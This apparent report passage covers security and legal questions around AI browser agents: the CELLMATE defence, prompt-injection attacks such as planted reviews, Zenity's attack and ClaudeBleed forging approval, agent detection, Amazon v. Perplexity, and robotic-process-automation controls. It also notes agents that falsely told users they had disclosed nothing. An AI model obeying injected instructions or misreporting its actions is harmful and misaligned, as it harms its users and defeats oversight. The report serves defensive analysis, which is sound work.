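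The researchers tested CELLMATE on GitLab, a service for storing code, with two tasks from WASP, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. The policies therefore allowed the agent only to read and write issues. The researchers assumed that the attacker had complete control, rather than relying on planted text to mislead a model. They wrote 12 scripts to pursue the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key, and CELLMATE blocked all of them.

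The test sets the formula's chance of an unwanted attempt at 100 per cent, and the mechanism still prevents the loss, which is good evidence that it works. The test doesn't measure how much damage remains in practice, because every attack needed an action that the policies forbade. A hijacked agent with permission to comment could still post an insult or a phishing link, and the researchers left such attacks out.

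CELLMATE slowed browsing slightly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25 per cent longer) with a list of 100 kinds of request, and 16.02 seconds (15 per cent longer) with a list of 300. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

Preparing the lists is a bigger obstacle. The researchers wrote entries for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and somebody would have to do the same for every site and update the list whenever the site changed. If a list omits an action or describes it wrongly, CELLMATE protects that action no better than the browser does today. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates.

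A model can choose the wrong policies. The three models tested picked the right set for at least 94 per cent of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value such as a maximum price, they got both the policies and the values right in 81 to 97 per cent of cases. An overly strict choice stops the task, while an overly generous one gives the agent back some of the authority CELLMATE was meant to remove. CELLMATE also refuses requests that don't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker".

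Even a correct limit can allow too much. A rule that allows orders under $50, for example, would let an agent place two orders of $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's comparison of seven AI browsers supports the same conclusion, though less directly. According to the University of Washington's summary, browsers that gave agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Those agents could also do less for their users.

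### The vendors' safeguards

Vendors accept that agents will sometimes go wrong. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI planned to find attacks with automated testing, train the model against them and respond quickly to new ones.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists several safeguards. Claude asks for confirmation before certain risky actions, such as downloading a file. When Claude works on its own, an automatic check examines each action for risk and hidden instructions before Claude takes it. Human researchers also keep looking for weaknesses.

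These measures make unwanted actions less frequent, and unlike CELLMATE, they can prevent mistakes in actions the agent has permission to take. An agent permitted to submit a return could still return the wrong shoes. A better model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including this one, and a confirmation prompt can catch the error if the user reads the prompt carefully.

Safeguards that lower an agent's error rate don't reduce the harm from the mistakes that still get through. Total harm also depends on how much people use agents. If the error rate halved while the number of tasks grew tenfold, total harm would be five times as high. The safeguards also have to hold up against attackers who can see them and adapt. Zenity says that its attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting, and ClaudeBleed supplied the user's approval without the user's involvement.

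Some of the vendors' measures reduce the agent's authority, usually for a whole site at a time. Anthropic lets users decide which sites Claude may use and blocks some high-risk categories of site. Atlas's logged-out mode also reduced authority, but its "Watch Mode" did not. Fortune (2025) described Watch Mode as a way to keep users aware of what the agent was doing on sensitive sites, and it relied on them to notice a problem in time.

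Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, advises users to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, this means not signing in to the main mailbox, GitHub or cloud services in an AI browser. Users can do this today without help from websites, but the agent then can't do tasks that need those accounts, such as sorting email.

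## Can a website or a court tell the agent from its user?

When an agent places an order its user didn't want, the shop's records may contain no sign of the agent. A website logs what arrives with each request, and an agent in the user's own browser sends the same things the user would. Courts have to use evidence like this to work out who acted. The leading case so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

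### The return in the shop's log

Suppose the shoe shop writes an entry for every request it receives. The entry for the return might look like this:

```
time        2026-06-15T10:32:07Z
account     8841
session     s-20417
ip          203.0.113.24
user_agent  Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; ...) AppleWebKit/537.36 ...
            Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
request     POST /orders/5512/return
result      accepted
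```

The shop looks up the cookie to find the account and the session. The label `s-20417` stands in for the cookie's value, because anyone who read the real value in the log could use it to enter the account. The IP address shows which internet connection the request came from, such as the customer's home broadband. The user-agent string, shortened here, is text the browser sends to describe itself.

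If an agent in the customer's own Chrome had submitted the return, only the time would differ. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post about the technical side of the case, says that an agent sharing all the user's cookies, passwords and stored data is "basically the user". A remote browser is easier to distinguish:

| Log field | User at home | Agent in the user's browser | Agent in a remote browser |
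| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 8841 | 8841 | 8841 |
| Session | s-20417 | s-20417 | A separate session |
| IP address | The user's home | The user's home | Usually a data centre |
| User-agent string | Chrome on a Mac | The same | Whatever the vendor's browser sends |

A data-centre address is only a clue that a visitor is an agent, because many people use a VPN or a company network that sends their traffic through a data centre. The shop doesn't want to turn those people away.

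### User-agent strings

An agent's vendor could put the agent's name in the user-agent string. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon complains that Comet sent the same string as Chrome.

The string is weak identification because any program can send any text. Browsers have also imitated each other's strings for decades. Chrome's string, in the log above, mentions Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari. According to Educated Guesswork, browsers do this because many sites search the string for a familiar name and change their pages if they don't find it. The maker of a new browser therefore has an ordinary reason to copy Chrome's string, whether or not the browser contains an agent.

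A string that only named Comet also wouldn't show whether the user or the agent clicked, since people can shop by hand in Comet. Amazon wanted a string that would show when the user had activated the agent, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon said this would let it block the agent, which gave Perplexity a strong reason not to send the string if doing so was voluntary.

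### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, replaces the unverified name with a cryptographic signature. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's vendor creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent's browser uses the private key to sign parts of each request.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.
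4. The shop decides what to allow that vendor's agent to do.

A signed request for the order page could look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /orders/5512 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent")
                 ;created=1781519527;expires=1781519587
                 ;keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
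Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The signature here covers the shop's host name and the vendor's address, and it expires after 60 seconds. Nobody can produce it without the private key, so it is much better evidence than a user-agent string. But it identifies the vendor, and the shop still doesn't learn what the user asked for.

OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent, which used a remote browser, signed its requests this way in 2025. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, has supported the proposal and checks these signatures. It is unconfirmed whether ChatGPT's current cloud browser, Gemini Spark or Muse signs its requests.

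Signing suits remote browsers best, because the vendor can keep the private key on its own machines. If the vendor put one shared key in an extension on millions of laptops, somebody would soon extract it. The vendor could instead issue a separate key to each installation or sign requests on its servers, but both take more work. A shop also can't tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or from an agent whose vendor doesn't take part. And if a remote browser signs everything it sends, the shop will receive signed requests even when the user has taken over, for example to type a password.

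### Behavioural detection

A site can instead look for behaviour unusual for a person. An agent may click the exact centre of a button without moving the pointer there first, fill in a long form all at once, or pause for several seconds between steps while its model responds. Sites can combine these signs with the IP address and technical details of the browser.

A website can detect an agent even when the agent doesn't identify itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon had spotted Comet's agent in early August 2025 although it presented itself as Chrome. He wrote that Amazon then blocked the agent, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* cites a report that Amazon had to build new detection systems to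 filter out Comet's traffic.

Amazon did something similar in September 2026 with Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a notice about an unauthorized agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon presumably recognized it by other means, which remain unconfirmed.

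Detectors that look for agent-like behaviour also flag people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 100 of every 10,000 visits to a shop, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of agent visits and 1 per cent of human visits. It would flag 90 visits by agents and 99 by people, so more than half of the flagged visits would be human. Some of these people would be using the assistive software described earlier, which also produces clicks without ordinary mouse movements. A shop might reasonably show flagged visitors an extra check, but the flag would be poor evidence in a dispute over one order.

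### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began with a product that was easy to tell from its users. According to Kaba, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" function placed customers' Amazon orders in 2024 through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba says this risked making returns difficult, because the orders weren't in the customers' own accounts. In November 2024, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store unless the companies reached terms.

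Comet worked in the customer's own account, which avoided the possible problem with returns and removed Perplexity's name from the order. Amazon objected in August and September 2025 and sent the demand letter on 31 October. Kaba gave Perplexity until the following Monday to identify Comet's agent openly and stop evading Amazon's blocks. Perplexity called the threat bullying, and Amazon sued in November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's claim that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful.

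The suit relied on two anti-hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. California's law, known as CDAFA, is similar but broader. Amazon asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts during the case.

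### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal court in California where Amazon sued.

Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social networks in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and one of its promotions caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) states the rule that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even if users willingly shared their logins.

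The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend can let him open the box, but the bank can still throw him out. In the same way, Facebook's users could share their accounts with Power, but Facebook could still bar Power from the computers it owned.

Amazon's history with Perplexity looked very similar. Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a block, which Perplexity got around. Kaba quoted the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" after permission is revoked doesn't excuse anyone.

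Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She considered the question close but found that Amazon would probably win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission made no difference. PYMNTS adds that she relied on *Power Ventures* to find that the cease-and-desist letter ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users.

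The injunction never took effect. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Judge Chesney denied Perplexity's requests for a delay and a $1 billion bond, and that Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit paused the order briefly, then on 17 March put it on hold for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

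### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, reports that one of the three appeal judges worried at the June hearing about "unintended consequences" if they upheld the injunction. On 4 August, the panel threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the court as the first federal appeals court to rule on agents and the CFAA.

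Judge Chesney had concentrated on whether Perplexity had authorization. The panel started with an earlier question, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer means to enter it, as the Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States*.
2. Only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but they don't contact Amazon.
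3. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant, as Comet's agent is called, is a tool.
4. The person using that tool to enter Amazon's computers is the customer.

Amazon's own expert accepted that Perplexity made no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

The last step is the most debatable. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't by itself clear Perplexity, because companies count as persons under the statute and a company can use tools. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon argued that Perplexity should answer for the Assistant's actions because its servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the site. That argument has some merit, since the customer asks for shoes but Perplexity's model chooses each click. The panel held that giving such instructions still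 didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. If Perplexity's access was unauthorized, the customers who asked for it might have committed a crime by helping, and the panel doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, since the state law also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

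The panel had to deal with *Power Ventures*, which it couldn't overrule. It pointed out that the earlier court had spent most of its effort on authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the court in 2016 had more or less assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook. The panel also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a trial court about a browser extension:

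| Case | What the software did | Who contacted the platform's servers | Hacking claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Power Ventures*, 2016 | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | Power, as the court assumed | Succeeded |
| *BrandTotal*, 2022 | Collected data Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's browser | Failed for this extension |
| *Perplexity*, 2026 | Browsed and shopped on Amazon for the user | The user's browser | Unlikely to succeed |

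The panel acknowledged that Comet's agent does more than BrandTotal's extension. But both have the same arrangement of computers, which Ropes & Gray considers the deciding fact.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the panel either. The panel found little proof of an actual security threat, and thought customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it if it shopped badly. It concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

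### How far the ruling goes

The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Its ruling covers the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, as applied to Comet on Amazon's site and based on the evidence so far. The panel decided only whether Amazon should get an injunction while the case continues.

The product's design therefore matters a great deal. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their users visit, but a remote browser makes that kind of connection. When ChatGPT's cloud browser returns the shoes, OpenAI's machine sends the request, so OpenAI couldn't use Perplexity's simplest argument. It could still argue that the customer controls the browser, as a person controls a rented computer, but the panel didn't consider such a case.

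As a result, the agents that are hardest to detect in a log also have the best defence under this ruling. A local agent's actions are hard to distinguish from its user's clicks for the same technical reason that the panel treated the user as the one who entered the site.

The ruling also assumes that the agent does what its user asks. If a planted review leads the Assistant to buy something, the user's browser still sends the request, but the user didn't choose the purchase. The panel's reasoning would probably still protect Perplexity from the hacking claim, but it offers little guidance on who should bear the loss.

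### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to the legal website FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the dispute returned to Judge Chesney's court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's servers directly, the second step of the panel's reasoning would fail for that part of the product.

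At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove those claims.

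### A site's terms and a user's choice of software

Amazon's objection is more than a technicality. It runs the store and holds its customers' addresses and payment details, and the attacks in the previous section show that its worry about misled agents is well founded. If Amazon knew which requests came from an agent, it could ask the customer to approve a purchase or stop an agent with a known flaw. Kaba adds a more everyday complaint, that Comet didn't offer customers the option to add an item to an existing delivery. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

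The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a delivery app is a business that stands between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Comet is also the browser in which the customer opens Amazon's pages. People already use browsers that block advertisements, translate text or read pages aloud, without asking the site first. Educated Guesswork argues that a browser should serve its user when the user's wishes conflict with the site's, and cites web standards bodies that take the same view. On this account, a customer who installs Comet has chosen it over Amazon's own presentation, which includes products that sellers have paid to promote.

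The blog also questions the security argument, because browsers have always had flaws that let attackers into accounts, and shops don't sue browser makers over them. This comparison seems to understate the risk from agents, since an attacker can hijack one with a few sentences in a product review, while an ordinary browser flaw takes skill to find. But it does count against banning one browser on security grounds.

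Other groups took positions on the case because the ruling would affect them. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The ACLU (2026) argued that liability for this kind of tool would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information with automated software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief supporting Perplexity and later praised the ruling as legally and technically correct because users operate the tool.

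Law professor Eric Goldman saw no easy answer to this problem in his comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If every site could turn its preferences into law, he wrote, people might have to research whether they have permission before visiting a page. But he also noted that Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

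### What users may still face

The panel found that the user accesses Amazon, which shifted attention to the user. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The notice shown to Muse users relies on those terms and includes a reminder that customers have agreed to them.

A customer who sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents may be breaking a contract. The shop is more likely to block the session or close the account than to sue over one returned pair of shoes, because in a lawsuit it would have to prove that the return caused it a loss. Closing the account could be a serious penalty for someone with years of purchases in it.

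Goldman also asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users. The panel's remarks about lenity make this look unlikely for ordinary shopping, but the panel didn't rule on the question.

The companies that make agents face larger risks. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server). Wilson Sonsini adds tortious interference, which could mean persuading customers to break their agreement with Amazon, and violating the federal law against getting around copy protection. Defeating a CFAA claim doesn't end these other claims. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but the trial court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

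### Who pays for the second pair

Suppose a customer asks an agent to return a pair of shoes, but it buys another pair for $80. The customer says they never ordered the second pair. The shop's log shows an order from the customer's account, on the customer's home connection, in a session that began with the correct password.

American law allowed software to make contracts long before browser agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, a contract can be valid even if nobody reviewed the program's actions. Federal law has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

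The dispute would be over attribution. Under the model law, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and either side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The shop would point to the login. The customer could produce the agent's task history, which shows an instruction to return shoes. The shop would probably reply that the customer chose the agent and let it into the account, and that the shop could not have known about the instruction. If the agent simply made a mistake, the shop has the better argument.

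The model law also lets an individual avoid the effects of some errors made while dealing with a company's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct them. This rule will rarely help, because most checkouts show a summary before the final button. It is also unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as an error by the individual.

Card rules ask a different question. For credit cards in the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if somebody other than the cardholder, without actual, implied or apparent authority, uses the card and the cardholder gets no benefit. The rule was written with thieves in mind, and it fits the possible outcomes unevenly:

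| What happened | Is the customer bound by the order? | Was the card use unauthorized? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstood and bought a pair for the customer | Probably | Probably not; the customer let the agent use the account and received the shoes |
| A planted review led the agent to buy a pair for the customer | Unclear | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
| A planted instruction sent a pair to the attacker | The customer has a fair argument against it | More likely; an outsider caused the purchase and the customer got nothing |

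These are readings of rules that don't mention browser agents. It is unconfirmed whether any court has decided a dispute of this kind.

The log can also decide a card dispute before it reaches a court. Under Visa's 2023 rules, a shop can defeat a fraud claim by showing at least two earlier, undisputed payments with the same card that match the disputed one on certain details, including either the IP address or the device. An agent in the customer's own browser matches on both, so the shop's evidence would look strong even if an attacker had caused the order. If the agent used a remote browser, the address and device would differ from those of the customer's earlier purchases, and the customer might win.

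Under European payment law, by contrast, a bank's record of a payment isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. An approval tied to an amount and a payee, as described earlier, gives the bank better evidence because the customer will have seen "80 euros" and the shop's name.

The customer's simplest remedy for the shoes is to send them back. European shoppers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and many American shops accept returns voluntarily. This doesn't help with a concert ticket or a hotel room for a fixed date, which the European rule excludes. The customer could also ask the agent's vendor for compensation, though vendors' terms commonly limit what they owe.

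### What an employer's audit log can prove

At work, the argument may be about blame instead of money. Suppose 200 client records are deleted through a bookkeeper's account at 14:05. The accounting service's audit log, a record of who did what, shows the bookkeeper's account, session and IP address. The bookkeeper says an agent did it while tidying up duplicates.

The audit log proves that the deletion came through the bookkeeper's session. It is also good evidence of which records were deleted and when, which the company needs to restore them. On its own, the log can't show whether the bookkeeper clicked "Delete", asked the agent to delete everything, or asked for something harmless that the agent got wrong. The bookkeeper's job could depend on which of these happened.

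Other records can help distinguish the agent's actions from the bookkeeper's. If the company manages the laptop, it may be able to see that an agent extension was installed and running at 14:05. Door records might show that the bookkeeper was out of the building. The most useful evidence is the agent's history, which includes the instruction it received, the pages it read and the clicks it made. If the history contains an instruction to merge duplicates and a click on "Delete" at 14:05, the bookkeeper is probably telling the truth.

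That history may be missing because the user or the vendor deleted it, or the company may be unable to inspect it because the bookkeeper used a personal account. The agent's closing summary is no substitute, because agents in Shahriar and colleagues' tests often wrongly assured users that they had disclosed nothing. An employee who deleted the records on purpose can also blame an agent, and the company can't disprove the claim from the service's log.

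Even if the agent had its own user account, the company would still need the task history to find out who asked for the deletion, particularly if several employees shared the agent.

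## How did earlier software robots use human logins?

Well before browser agents existed, many employers ran software robots that log in to office applications and click through them, so they had to decide whose account a robot should use. Companies use this technique, called robotic process automation (RPA), mainly where an application has no usable API and the software has to work through the screens made for people. Budgeting apps did something similar for consumers by logging in to banks with customers' passwords.

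### A robot that follows a script

Suppose the shoe shop's warehouse runs an old stock program with no API, and a clerk types every returned pair into it by hand. An RPA developer can record the clerk entering one return, or build the same steps in an editor:

```
log in to the stock program
for each row in today's returns:
    click "New receipt"
    type the order number into "Order"
    type the item into "Item"
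    type the customer's reason into "Notes"
    click "Save"
    if "Saved" doesn't appear, stop and alert the clerk
```

The robot finds each button by its label, its place in the window's structure or a stored picture of it. If the program's maker renames "New receipt" or moves it into a menu, the robot stops, and somebody has to repair the script.

The typical cost of these repairs is unconfirmed, and the robots' owners may not know it either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, said in its 2020 financial report that over 70 robots freed up more than 240,000 hours of work a year, according to its Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG, 2026). That is about 3,400 hours per robot, or more than one and a half full-time jobs.

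The inspector general's auditors found in November 2023 that the figure was unreliable because GSA hadn't checked the hours with the people who used the robots. GSA also hadn't tracked what the robots cost, so it couldn't tell whether they saved money. GSA OIG's later *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* concluded that GSA had taken appropriate steps to fix this.

### Attended and unattended robots

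UiPath, a major vendor of robotic process automation (RPA), distinguishes between attended and unattended robots. An attended robot works on an employee's computer while the employee is there. It runs under the employee's account and has exactly the employee's rights. For example, after the employee logs in to the expense system, the robot can fill in and submit a report. Attended robots from Infor, another vendor, similarly run in the employee's existing Windows session, where the employee can see them (*Modes to run the automation*).

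An attended robot's access is therefore much like that of a browser agent in the user's own browser. But UiPath's main worry is that the employee will misuse the robot. Its *What are attended automations* warns that there is "no security isolation" between the employee and the robot. If a robot submits an expense report and then logs in as a manager to approve it, the employee could pause the robot after that login and approve any report in the system. UiPath's rule is that an attended robot may use only credentials its user already has. This prevents the employee from gaining extra authority through the robot, but the robot can still do everything the employee can.

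An unattended robot runs without a person present, on a schedule or when an event triggers it. UiPath recommends giving it a robot account, which belongs to software rather than a person. This kind of robot is suited to approving expense reports that meet a fixed rule, such as a maximum amount. An administrator supplies the robot's login, so no employee has to work in a session that can approve reports.

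| | Attended robot | Unattended robot | Agent in the user's own browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | The employee's | A robot account | The user's |
| Next step comes from | A script | A script | A model that reads the page |
| Name in the application's log | The employee's | The robot's, if it has its own login there | The user's |

### Vaults, roles and logs

An unattended robot needs a password for the stock program, and the company doesn't want that password in the script, where every developer could read it. It can keep the password in a credential vault, a secure store that releases secrets only to approved users and programs. UiPath's management software, Orchestrator, works with several, including products from CyberArk and HashiCorp, according to UiPath's *Orchestrator user guide*. For the warehouse robot, the process would be roughly this:

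1. An administrator creates a user for the robot in the stock program and saves its password in the vault.
2. The developer writes only the name of the stored login, such as `StockLogin`, in the script.
3. When the robot runs, it fetches the password through Orchestrator and types it into the login page.
4. The company keeps a record of who manages and obtains the password.

A vault controls who can get the password but doesn't limit what the robot can do with it. The stock program has to do that, through a role that lets the robot record returns but not, say, write off stock. Orchestrator's own roles cover only the robot's access to scripts, stored logins and other resources inside Orchestrator.

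Orchestrator also keeps a log of each run. If a wrong entry appears in the stock program, the company can compare that program's log, which includes the robot's name, with Orchestrator's record of the robot's steps. The bookkeeper in the previous section needed this kind of record.

The US government requires something similar of its agencies. A 2019 memo from the White House budget office, quoted in GSA's *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), says that the identities of "digital workers" must be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". According to Federal News Network, GSA urges agencies in its guidance to give every robot a sponsor, usually an executive who is accountable for it, and a custodian who oversees its daily work.

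### What auditors found at GSA

GSA's own robots show how hard these controls are to maintain. It had 119 active robots in December 2022 and had retired another 24. The inspector general's auditors compared its practice with its written policies, and reported the results in GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024):

| Control | What the auditors found |
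| --- | --- |
| Alerts when a robot reads or moves more data than authorized | GSA never developed them |
| Weekly review of each robot's logs by its custodians | The custodians never had access to the logs |
| Yearly review of each robot | GSA didn't complete them |
| Security plans that describe robots' access | None of 16 plans met the policy, and 7 didn't mention robots |
| Prompt removal of custodians' access to retired robots | Late or missing for 55 of 56 custodians |
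| Removal of developers' access to retired robots | Not done for any of the 13 developers |

In one case, seven custodians kept access to a retired robot for almost ten months. The robot had handled social security numbers. The programme's director said that when they set the programme up, nobody had considered how to retire a robot.

Staff told the auditors that many of the monitoring rules were unrealistic. In February 2023, GSA deleted the table's first three requirements from its policy instead of meeting them.

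GSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed some of their criticism. It pointed out that its 14-day deadline applied to notifying account managers, not to removing access. It also said its robots couldn't delete or overwrite data unless a developer had programmed them to. The auditors don't describe any misuse of the leftover access. In an April 2026 copy of the audit's web page, GSA OIG still listed four of the seven recommendations as open.

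This is only one agency and may not be typical, but it had a written policy, named custodians and a security staff, and its robots only followed scripts.

### Apps that logged in to banks

Consumers' robots had fewer controls from the start. Since around 1999, companies known as account aggregators have collected people's balances and transactions from many banks so that other apps can use them. Under the original method, called screen scraping, a budgeting app would work like this:

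1. The customer types their bank username and password into the app.
2. The aggregator stores them.
3. Every night, its software logs in to the bank's website as the customer.
4. It finds the balances and transactions in the pages and copies them into the app.

The app only needs to read account data, but the password may also let anyone who has it pay bills or change the address. The customer can only withdraw the app's access by changing the password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it. The bank sees a login with the right password, perhaps from an unfamiliar data centre.

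Instead of logging in as the customer, software can use an API with a scoped token, such as a token that can only read the accounts the customer picks. In *Financial data needs its USB*, FS-ISAC, a group that shares security information among financial companies, compares sharing a login to handing over one's keys and using an API to opening the door.

### Europe's directive

The European Union's second payment services directive, PSD2, requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment accounts, or start payments from them, with the customer's consent. The European Commission proposed it in July 2013, the EU adopted it in November 2015, and it applied from 13 January 2018. A bank can't require the company to sign a contract with it first. A company that provides an account information service may read only the accounts the customer has designated, and may use the data only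 for that service.

The technical rules for this access took effect on 14 September 2019, as part of the regulation that sets out strong customer authentication. Banks could build a dedicated interface, normally an API, or let licensed companies use the same web pages as customers. Either way, the company had to identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. A bank that built an API also had to keep its customer pages available as a backup, unless its regulator granted an exemption.

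So Europe still allowed companies to screen-scrape payment accounts, but they had to get a licence and identify themselves. A company that used the backup route also had to log the data it accessed. The directive mostly did not cover savings and investment accounts.

### Private agreements and section 1033 in the United States

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in 2010, in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't finish the rule to implement it until October 2024. In the meantime, banks and data companies made their own arrangements. For instance, JPMorgan Chase and the software company Intuit announced an agreement in January 2017 to replace password sharing with an API.

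An industry body, the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), wrote a common standard for these connections. Carpenter (2021) told a congressional task force that it had launched less than three years earlier. By April 2026, according to FDX's *Call for Input Agentic AI OpenFinance* (2026), more than 114 million customer accounts were connected through APIs following the standard. Scraping continues where banks offer no better connection. Morningstar, which sells an aggregation service to financial advisers, says it keeps screen-scraping connections for accounts that are hard to reach otherwise.

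The CFPB's 2024 rule would have made API access a legal requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule requires banks with at least $850 million in assets, among others, to share 24 months of transactions with companies the customer has authorized. Those companies may use the data only as far as the requested service reasonably needs, and the customer's consent lasts at most a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment*. The largest banks had until 1 April 2026 to comply, and the smallest covered banks had until 2030.

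The rule also barred banks from charging for this access. Banks object that secure APIs are expensive to run, and want the companies that use them to cover the cost. App companies and aggregators reply that the data belongs to the customer, and that a bank could charge enough to shut out a competitor. Bank groups sued the day the CFPB finalized the rule.

Under new leadership, the CFPB decided to reconsider the rule. In August 2025, it asked for comments on fees, security, privacy, and who may act as a customer's representative (*Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, 2025). The court suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, so the first deadline passed without effect.

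JPMorgan had meanwhile begun asking aggregators to pay. It reached a deal with Plaid, one of the largest, in September 2025, but the companies didn't publish the price.

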